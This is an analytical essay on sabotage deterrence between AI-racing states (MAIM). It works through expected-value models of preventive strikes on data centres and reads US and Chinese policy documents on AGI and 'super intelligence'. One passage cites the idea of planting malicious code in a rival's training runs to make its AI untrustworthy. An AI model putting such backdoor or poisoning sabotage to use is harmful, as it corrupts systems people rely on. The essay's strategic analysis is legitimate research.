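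Whether a delay would be enough depends on how far behind the attacker is. For China, whose best models trail by about seven months, a six-month delay would nearly close the gap. The same delay would do little for Russia, which is much further behind and would have to keep attacking. IAPS suggests that Russia may still have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

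Repeated attacks slow the leader. If each one sets the leader back two months and the rival attacks every six months, the leader advances at two-thirds of its normal pace. Abecassis has seen something like this in tabletop exercises, where participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. Even physical strikes never halted AI development in the games Abecassis had seen by April 2025, though Abecassis admits that this is a small sample.

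If both sides slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. The delay could still help if they used the time to make their systems safer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to divert money and staff from research to protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

Sabotage might harm the leader in AI more by making it doubt its systems than by delaying them. IAPS notes that an attacker could plant malicious code in the leader's training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The leader might then hesitate to trust its AI with military work, and its military advantage depends on that trust.

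### Whether the leader would believe the threat

A state that threatens sabotage must also consider how the victim would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. According to IAPS, China has no long-range missile that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear, so Washington might mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

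Current international norms also favour the leader, because they treat training AI as normal commercial activity but don't accept missile strikes on another country's computers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as governments understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. They may be right about how norms develop, but people accepted mutual assured destruction only after seeing what nuclear weapons did to two cities. Governments would have to accept MAIM, a comparable doctrine, before anyone has seen a superintelligence.

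Escalating gradually could make the threat more believable. MIRI and IAPS both accept that a state can show its resolve by starting with minor sabotage instead of missile strikes, and that this leaves the other side time to negotiate.

But minor sabotage has to be noticed to have this effect, and MAIM's proponents make conflicting arguments on this point. Hendrycks and colleagues praise covert attacks because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame a software bug. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can show a rival where the line is, but an attack can't do that if the rival mistakes it for a bug. They also reply to Wildeford and Delaney that MAIM doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker, because the risk of losing the project is a deterrent whoever the saboteur is. That works as a general discouragement, but a government can't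 negotiate with an unknown attacker or learn what would satisfy it.

A Chinese threat would face another complication, because it would be aimed at Washington while private American companies decide how fast to develop AI. For the threat to work, the US government would have to believe it and then make the companies slow down. MIRI warns that the government might instead leave them alone, for fear that intervening would spoil America's chance of winning.

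### What a state gets for stopping

Even a completely believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that the state loses the project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it might as well try.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose that a state values dominance at 100, its project costs 5, and its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. Giving up is worth 0. Racing is worth

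0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

so the state races. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to change its mind, which is far beyond what anyone expects from cyberattacks. Risk-averse leaders would settle for less, as MIRI notes, but leaders who thought that losing the race meant subjugation would need an even greater deterrent.

The alternative is to punish the state as well as stop the project. An extra penalty worth 10, such as damage to its wider economy, would turn the 5 into −5. MIRI argues that MAIM would probably have to rely on such punishment, and that this is more likely to lead to war than threats limited to the project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racing state would spend money on protection, slow its own research and reveal its hostile intentions, after which others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps sound very similar to the punishment MIRI is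 worried about.

A threat of sabotage will also make the leader stop only if it expects that its rivals will then leave its AI alone and won't overtake it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence, and that an American pledge to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia, for example. This distrust explains why a state might turn to sabotage, but it also makes a deal harder, because the United States has no more reason to trust a Chinese promise to stop.

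IAPS considers one way to make an American promise binding. Developers could instruct the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same rule. The United States might not want to accept this limit, and China would need a way to check that the AI had the instruction and obeyed it.

The more realistic bargain is a slowdown on both sides, which IAPS thinks China would probably accept if it were worried enough to attack. Each government would still need inspections to know whether the other was cheating. MAIM is much more convincing as a way to enforce such an agreement than as a substitute for one. In its most stable form, it is an arms control agreement with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they describe its tools as scaffolding for agreements that states can enforce.

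### When a preventive attack pays

If deterrence fails, a rival has to decide whether to carry out the threat. A preventive attack pays if

s × p × V > C

where s is the chance that the attack works, p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, V is what the attacker would lose under that dominance, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Let V be 100, and let C be 20 for a missile strike on data centres. That is the expected cost of a 10% chance of a nuclear war twice as bad as foreign domination. The other numbers are equally illustrative.

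| Leaders considering a strike | s | p | s × p × V | C | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that AI brings dominance | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 20 | No |
| See a rival's intelligence explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 20 | Yes |

If s is 0.6, the strike becomes worthwhile when leaders put p above one in three. Nobody can measure p, so the decision could depend on which adviser's estimate they believe.

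A covert cyberattack is much easier to justify. If it has only a 20% chance of working but means a loss of 1, even the doubtful leaders expect to save 2 and go ahead. This is probably why people who disagree about MAIM still tend to expect milder sabotage.

The inequality compares an attack only with doing nothing. Stealing the model might be better than either, because the state would get a copy and run less risk of war. A state that expects to keep up by theft and imitation should also lower its estimate of p.

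A war over Taiwan would make an attack on data centres more likely. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race increases the danger of such a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If China and the United States were already fighting, each would have less to lose by attacking the other's data centres, and IAPS notes that strikes on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

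The fullest study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), which examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025) quotes the four variables in the RAND framework: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first affects p and V, and the next two are s and C. The fourth matters because a rival's dominance does much less harm if the rival is likely to leave others alone.

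Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A possible reason, based on the inequality, is that a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons and defences, which raise s and lower C. This fits poorly with MAIM, which relies on threats from the states that are behind. If they are right, the leader is the more likely attacker, and its target could be a follower that is about to catch up.

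### Precedents, games and beliefs

The historical cases suggest that the harm a rival could do in retaliation matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the example of American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call analogous to MAIM. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so the Iranian case is weak evidence of whether either would bomb the other's data centres.

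A rival's nuclear weapons don't rule out deterring it with threats of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

War games give a more alarming picture than the RAND study. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers say that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". These results are weak evidence about real governments, because people playing a game about transformative AI start with a much higher p than most politicians, and nobody dies if they get it wrong. The games are better evidence of what leaders might do if they already believed in the threat.

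*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses mathematical games instead of human players. Conditions for cooperation could emerge when the games include risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. A rival's fear that the leader will lose control of its AI then helps cooperation, because the leader has reason to fear the same thing.

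The RAND researchers who have sought alternatives to MAIM mostly want to make attacks harder. In the revised paper, as Clark quotes it, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, and Mazarr proposes the same, along with mutual promises not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centres to stay vulnerable, because MAIM works only if they are.

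In the second row of the table, halving s to 0.3 reduces the expected gain from 36 to 18, and the strike is no longer worthwhile. Protection therefore helps once it is in place, but while it is being built, a rival may conclude that it must attack before it is finished. The safest time to build it is early, while other governments still think that p is low. Mazarr's comparison with nuclear strategy supports this view. The Cold War did not become a direct war between the superpowers because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the standard response to a rival's progress.

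Mazarr also expects superintelligence to come through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side wins, and so thinks the temptation to strike will be smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Mazarr accepts that leaders might still act on a mistaken belief that there is such a moment. The RAND study puts the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive, lasting military advantages. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading leaders of this may get them to take AI safety seriously but may also give them a reason to go to war.

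## Reading what the US government assumes

Whether another state would sabotage American AI depends partly on what it thinks Washington is trying to build. Official documents are the main public evidence, and they are easy to misread, because American officials have written about an AI "race" for years without agreeing on where it ends. Four questions help to separate commitments from rhetoric:

- Does the document define a threshold, so that a reader could tell whether a system had crossed it?
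- Does it give a date for the crossing?
- Does it give anyone money, or a duty with a deadline?
- Or does it only borrow the word?

A budget or a deadline is better evidence of what the government assumes than a preamble, because officials have to act on it and others can see if they fail. It also matters who issued the document, since laws bind the whole government, executive orders bind federal agencies, and an advisory commission's recommendations aren't binding.

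### From a Manhattan Project to a drive for adoption

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to making superintelligence a national goal. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which it described as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching people is enough for AGI in the usual sense, but surpassing the sharpest minds at every task would meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, so the recommendation left unclear which of the two Congress would be funding.

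The commission gave no date or sum, but it asked for specific powers, including the power to award multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the rules that put defence orders ahead of others. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because the US Army ran that project in secret, whereas the commission wanted to pay private companies to speed up work they were already doing.

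A year later President Trump used the same comparison but left out the goal. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. It compares a new Department of Energy programme for using AI in scientific research with the Manhattan Project.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also describes a race with no finishing line, and it sets no threshold for AGI or superintelligence. Trump had commissioned it that January in an order (Federal Register, 2025) that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order defines AI but not dominance. The plan gives agencies dozens of tasks, such as loosening regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres, and exporting American chips and models to friendly countries. In the plan, winning means having the largest AI industry and setting the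 world's technical standards, and a country can do better or worse at that each year. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarises the plan in one line that mentions only the removal of "onerous regulations".

The National Security Strategy of November 2025 is vaguer. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) quotes the earlier document's main statements on technology. One is that the United States wants its technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to drive the world forward. Another is that economic and technological preeminence is the surest way to prevent a large war "in the long term". AI is one of three technologies named here, and a country maintains preeminence for decades, so these statements don't support the idea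 of a single decisive moment.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has stricter deadlines, but they apply to products that companies already sell. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", launched seven priority projects and demanded that new commercial models reach military users within 30 days of their public release. He also argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its developers intend. Accepting imperfect alignment may be defensible for software that drafts reports or sorts intelligence, but it would be reckless for a superintelligence, which suggests that Hegseth didn't have one in mind.

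### One mention of AGI

The *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, which the White House published in August 2026 because a 2022 law requires it, mentions AGI once. It lists AI among potentially transformative technologies, along with biotechnology and quantum technology, and notes that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The strategy doesn't define AGI or allocate any money to it, and it describes the timelines for all these technologies as uncertain.

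It advises leading in such technologies so that a breakthrough elsewhere doesn't take the United States by surprise. That precaution makes sense even to someone who thinks AGI is unlikely, so the advice doesn't show that the White House expects AGI soon, or at all.

The strategy sets a goal of "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. Officials would hardly have set the lower goal for AI if they expected it to decide every other contest. The strategy also directs agencies to use federal research money where it complements private investment and to rely more on companies as a technology gets closer to use, which is nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project.

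According to the strategy, an enemy trying to disarm American nuclear forces would have to deal with submarines, dispersed missiles and bombers all at once, and "no single breakthrough defeats all three". Fearon would agree, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring so many breakthroughs together that this variety wouldn't help. The quotation comes from a passage about backup systems in general, so it is weak evidence that anyone in the White House has thought about superintelligence and dismissed it.

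### A committee with two deadlines

Congress has gone further than the White House by making specific officials responsible for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of the Pentagon's research, purchasing, intelligence and budget. Unlike outside advisers, people this senior can change what the department buys.

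The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including any that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Analyse how technologies that could lead to AGI are likely to develop, from frontier models and agents to chips modelled on the brain.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders.
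5. Draw up a strategy for using such AI, with measurable goals, an estimate of the money and staff needed, and ways for people to override the machine.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences against it.

The act provides no money for any of this. It also gives no date for AGI, since estimating the dates is part of the committee's work. The act doesn't define AGI either. Before the provision became law, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task".

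The committee's choice of definition could determine its conclusions. CNAS uses a loose standard, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. By that standard AGI has arguably arrived, and the committee should be writing rules for models the Pentagon can buy today. If the committee uses IBM's standard instead, AGI is still something to plan for. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems doesn't settle the question, because the comparison changes with every release, and a model that would have qualified when the act passed may be out of date by now.

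It is unclear whether the committee has met. The act requires it to meet at least every three months, so if it began on time it should have met at least twice by December 2026, but the Pentagon doesn't have to announce the meetings. The Pentagon must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. Unless Congress extends the provision, it expires on 31 December 2027, leaving the committee eleven months after the report deadline to act on its findings.

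The table answers the first three questions for six of the documents.

| Document | Threshold | Date for crossing it | Money or duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | AGI, defined in two incompatible ways | None | Asks Congress for funds and contracting powers |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | None | Dozens of tasks for agencies |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | None | None | None specific to AGI |
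| Defence act, Section 1535, December 2025 | AGI, undefined | None, but the committee must forecast | Six tasks and two deadlines, no funds |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | None | None | Seven projects and a 30-day rule for new models |
| Science and technology strategy, August 2026 | AGI, undefined | "Uncertain" | Duties for AI in general |

Only the commission asked the government to build AGI, and Congress was free to ignore its advice. Section 1535 directs the Pentagon to prepare for AGI without assuming that anyone will build it.

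### How AI became "super intelligence"

None of these documents made superintelligence a goal, but in September 2026 the word began to appear across the government, for reasons largely unrelated to any threshold.

*Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump had been looking for a new name for AI amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs. He polled his followers on Truth Social, and "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that all US documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on. In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings that it could kill everyone to a hoax. Walker notes that it is unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the term's existing meaning.

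A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that makes the change official. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that agencies must use the new name in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but needn't rewrite old rules, contracts or grants. The only consultation the order cites is another Truth Social poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

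The order gives "super intelligence" the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments. This definition requires no comparison with human ability, so a spam filter qualifies. Of the six things that a full definition of superintelligence would settle, it comes closest to settling autonomy, since people must define the objectives.

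The White House justified the change by arguing, wrongly, that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which set out the hope of making machines that use language, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. Good later expected such self-improvement to produce an intelligence explosion. The White House also gave a better reason, that "artificial" suggests a mere imitation of human thought, but many other names would have avoided that suggestion without taking a word that already had a meaning. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) wrote that Trump was rebranding AI "with an existing term of art".

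Official use spread quickly. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The force is separate from the steering committee that Congress ordered, although its name makes it sound like the body responsible for superintelligence.

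By December, federal agencies were using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls an agreement on AI supply chains its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. He defended the new name again on 4 December, but said "Sometimes it might be too super."

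California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for frontier models that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". If Lieu is right, Congress will use the term only for models at or near that threshold, while the executive branch uses it for the industry as a whole.

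Congress hasn't had to choose yet. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves the statutory definition of AI unchanged. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legal wording for a federal definition of "super intelligence". Copying the definition of AI would put the confusion into law, but including a real comparison to human ability would make the term somewhat more useful again.

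### What an official statement can still reveal

Before September, an official who wrote "superintelligence" was probably writing about a future machine. Readers can no longer infer that from the word. Suppose that one in ten official AI documents is about a future threshold, and that officials used to put the word in 80% of those documents and 2% of the others. A document containing the word would then have had about an 82% chance of being about the threshold. If agencies now put "super intelligence" in every AI document, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for any official AI document. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

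Spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the new official name from the researchers' term. The official name is two words with capital letters and the researchers' term is one word without them, but they sound the same in a speech. Even the summary line above Dickey's article, written for specialists in privacy and AI law, spells the new name as one word.

A better test is to replace the term with its legal definition. The State Department's flagship effort still makes sense as an ordinary supply-chain policy if it concerns "machine-based systems that make predictions." A statement that "super intelligence" could escape human control by 2030 makes no sense if it refers to spam filters, so its author must mean something more. When both readings make sense, readers can look for a comparison with human ability or a duty that would be pointless for current products.

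Mistakes in either direction could be dangerous. Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage "super intelligence" and "not rein it in". A foreign analyst who took the term in its older sense would think Trump had announced an attempt to build superintelligence without safeguards, which is what MAIM's threats of sabotage are supposed to deter. Most governments now know about the renaming and will discount such remarks, so if Washington did start a programme to build superintelligence, they might dismiss the announcement as another press release about AI.

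The confusion also affects domestic law. The day after the speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal as drawing a line at one type of AI. Under the executive order's definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI. A bill with its own definition would avoid the problem in court, but the confusion would remain in headlines and campaign speeches.

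The steering committee's report will be an early test of how the Pentagon handles the terminology. Congress asked for findings about AGI, and the president's order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports. Unless the report defines both terms on the first page, readers may not be able to tell which findings concern AGI and which concern the software the Pentagon already uses.

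### A breakthrough or a market

The differences in vocabulary reflect a disagreement in Washington about what there is to win. The commission's members expected a breakthrough so valuable that the country should organise itself to reach it first. Others see a long contest over who adopts AI fastest and whose chips and models the rest of the world buys. The Action Plan and the Pentagon's strategy reflect this second view.

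Support for deregulation is poor evidence of what an official believes about superintelligence, because both sides talk about a race and can support the same policy for different reasons. A December 2025 order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" and concludes that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". Someone who expected superintelligence in 2028 and trusted the companies to control it could support that order, and so could someone who only wanted the companies to sell more software. Both could also support working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which is how Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, sums up the approach that Vice President JD Vance presented alongside the renaming order.

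Chip exports are better evidence. An official who expects a decisive machine within a few years would want to keep chips away from China, while one who sees a contest over market share would want to sell them so that Chinese buyers don't turn to Huawei. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest, and that this could happen soon. It doesn't prove that he rejects the idea of a threshold, since he may have wanted the money or a better relationship with Beijing.

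Security at the labs is another test of what the government assumes. A government that thought a file of model weights might decide the balance of power would guard it like a nuclear secret. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 goes some way toward this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security. But protecting government networks is worthwhile whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so the order is only weak evidence that the government believes in a threshold.

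Trump often talks as if he expects a decisive breakthrough. At the United Nations he presented the race with China as one that America has to win, and predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution. But that comparison better fits the view that AI will shift power gradually. Industrialisation made Britain the leading power over decades, largely through factories and exports, and other countries caught up.

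On the public evidence, the executive branch is competing for AI adoption and exports while Congress takes some modest precautions against AGI. Classified plans could differ. Officials could also change their minds within weeks if a lab showed them an intelligence explosion under way, and a foreign government relying on the published strategies would have no warning of the shift.

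## Reading what China and other states assume

Americans who read Chinese documents have the same difficulty, and they also have to translate them. China's leaders would have strong reasons to race for, steal or sabotage a superintelligent system if they expected a single AI system to be decisive, but they would mostly want chips and customers if they expected decades of industrial competition. In public, they sound as if they expect long industrial competition, although several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI and one has named superintelligence as its goal.

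### Terms that translate badly

The standard Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. Its first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and officials often use the term for the kind of versatile AI that already exists. In an essay for High Capacity, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites measures the city of Beijing published in 2023 to promote 通用人工智能, which Chan translates as "general-purpose AI". Chan found in them the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications, but no expectation that society would change radically.

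Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, describes the same measures as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Each reading has some support. The measures call for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, which sounds like a research goal, but they also cover compilers, finance and self-driving cars.

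| Chinese term | Usual translation | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 | Artificial intelligence | Nothing unusual |
| 通用人工智能 | AGI | May only mean AI with many uses |
| 通用大模型 | General large model | The opposite of a model built for one industry |
| 超级人工智能 | Superintelligence | Close to English usage |
| 智能爆发 | Intelligence explosion | Some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence |

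The surrounding text usually shows which sense of 通用人工智能 a writer intends. *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026), an essay in the state newspaper Guangming Daily, puts the English letters "AGI" next to the term and discusses calls for a pause, so it is clearly about AGI in the English sense.

Chinese has a separate, much less ambiguous term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能. 彭 and 曾 (2026) distinguish superintelligence from AGI in the opening lines of *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a People's Daily dialogue about why the world is paying attention to it. Academics also use the English abbreviation, as in the title of a Fudan University report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026). But 超级人工智能 doesn't appear in any of the official passages that Jamestown quotes as evidence of China's ambitions.

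The two governments could therefore misread each other. An American may see "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan for smarter factories, and a Chinese official may see "super intelligence" in an American announcement about ordinary software.

### Evidence of a race

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), made the boldest statement, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In Wu's roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts for them by using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them, which is essentially the process Good described.

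Wu was speaking at Alibaba's cloud-computing conference, and a company that rents out computing power benefits if its customers expect to need much more of it. He may sincerely want superintelligence, but Alibaba's spending is too modest to suggest that the company expects to build it first. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

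Chan also told the committee that DeepSeek talks about trying to achieve AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is one of several Chinese technology leaders who openly discuss that goal. More recently the talk has moved on to AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Wu's roadmap is an exception, at least on paper. The distinction matters because a company that expects AI to go far beyond skilled workers, rather than just match them, has a reason to worry about who controls it as well as a reason to build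 products.

The case that the Chinese state itself is racing rests mainly on Jamestown's history of Chinese policy. The 2017 national AI plan made "general" AI models a research subject. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI by any reasonable reading. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai started an AGI research programme in April 2025. Jamestown's best argument is that the national government treats research breakthroughs and wide adoption as parts of one strategy, so its enthusiasm for AI in factories doesn't prove that it is indifferent to AGI.

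That is a fair warning, but Jamestown also finds AGI in places where officials may have meant something else. It treats contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for new *applications* of general AI as evidence. In June 2025, the industry ministry told its units to plan for both "general large models" and models for particular industries. Jamestown concluded that AGI was now built into industrial strategy, but the ministry could just as well have meant chatbots.

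One English translation of Xi Jinping's remarks implies a threshold that is absent from the Chinese. In April 2025, Xi urged the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to 占领先机、赢得优势. Jamestown translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and later in the same article as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". No word in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". 先机 means the benefit of acting early, which a company might also seek in ordinary commercial competition.

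American companies have a stake in this question. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power". That is surely true, but a country can lead in AI without building superintelligence. An article in The Wire China argues instead that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it.

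### A policy measured in adoption

The main evidence that China is not racing toward superintelligence is "AI Plus", a policy that its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. It calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. These targets are for the use of AI, and because they have dates, they are better evidence of China's aims than speeches about winning.

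Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and public services. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan and a target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. But Chan does describe China's programme to make advanced chips at home as "Manhattan Project-like". The chips would help China develop superintelligence, but it would want its own supply for phones, cars and missiles anyway.

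Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, explained the commercial reasoning in June 2026. He said China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but about having more factories, more industries and cost-conscious owners (Asia Times, 2026). Zhu expects the companies that install AI systems and retrain workers to make more money than the ones that build the models. Each percentage point of factory output saved from waste adds to profit, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

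Chinese companies also give away the weights of their best models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes three models released in 2026 that anyone may download and run without a licence fee. All three save computing power by using only a small part of the network at a time. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) for each piece of text, or just under 4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 3%.

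This efficiency fits either answer, since a lab short of chips needs it whatever it wants to build. Publishing the weights is more revealing, because a government that thought such a file could soon decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let a company put it on the internet. One objection is that these models are some months behind the American ones, so they aren't the ones that would matter. Giving models away also helps a follower by making its rivals' expensive products harder to sell.

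CNAS examined China's intentions through four lenses and concluded that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. This seems to be the best short answer, and it makes China look more like the United States than either side tends to admit. In both countries, some companies name AGI as a distant goal, while the government mostly wants AI put to use.

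In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Kahl (2026) expects the competition to split into several contests, over models, computing power, technical standards and AI in physical machines. The United States could win some and China others, which Kahl calls an asymmetric form of bipolarity. Kahl reads the Trump administration's Action Plan, *Winning the AI Race*, as assuming a single finish line. That assumption fits the plan's title better than the tasks it gives to agencies. If Kahl is right, Americans who watch only frontier models may overlook a contest they are losing. An essay in American Affairs criticises Americans for judging China by benchmarks, data centres and AGI timelines, when China became a peer competitor by selling good-enough products very cheaply.

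### What a shortage of chips does to stated aims

Chan said that if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage". Kahl estimates that American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. So China has an obvious motive to say that it is competing for something other than AGI, whether or not its leaders would pursue AGI if they had more chips.

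If Beijing secretly wanted superintelligence but couldn't get the hardware, it would praise AI applications, build a domestic chip industry, call for international cooperation and tell its companies to use chips efficiently. It would do the same if it had no interest in superintelligence. Official statements about adoption are therefore weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, and its response to offers of more chips is better evidence.

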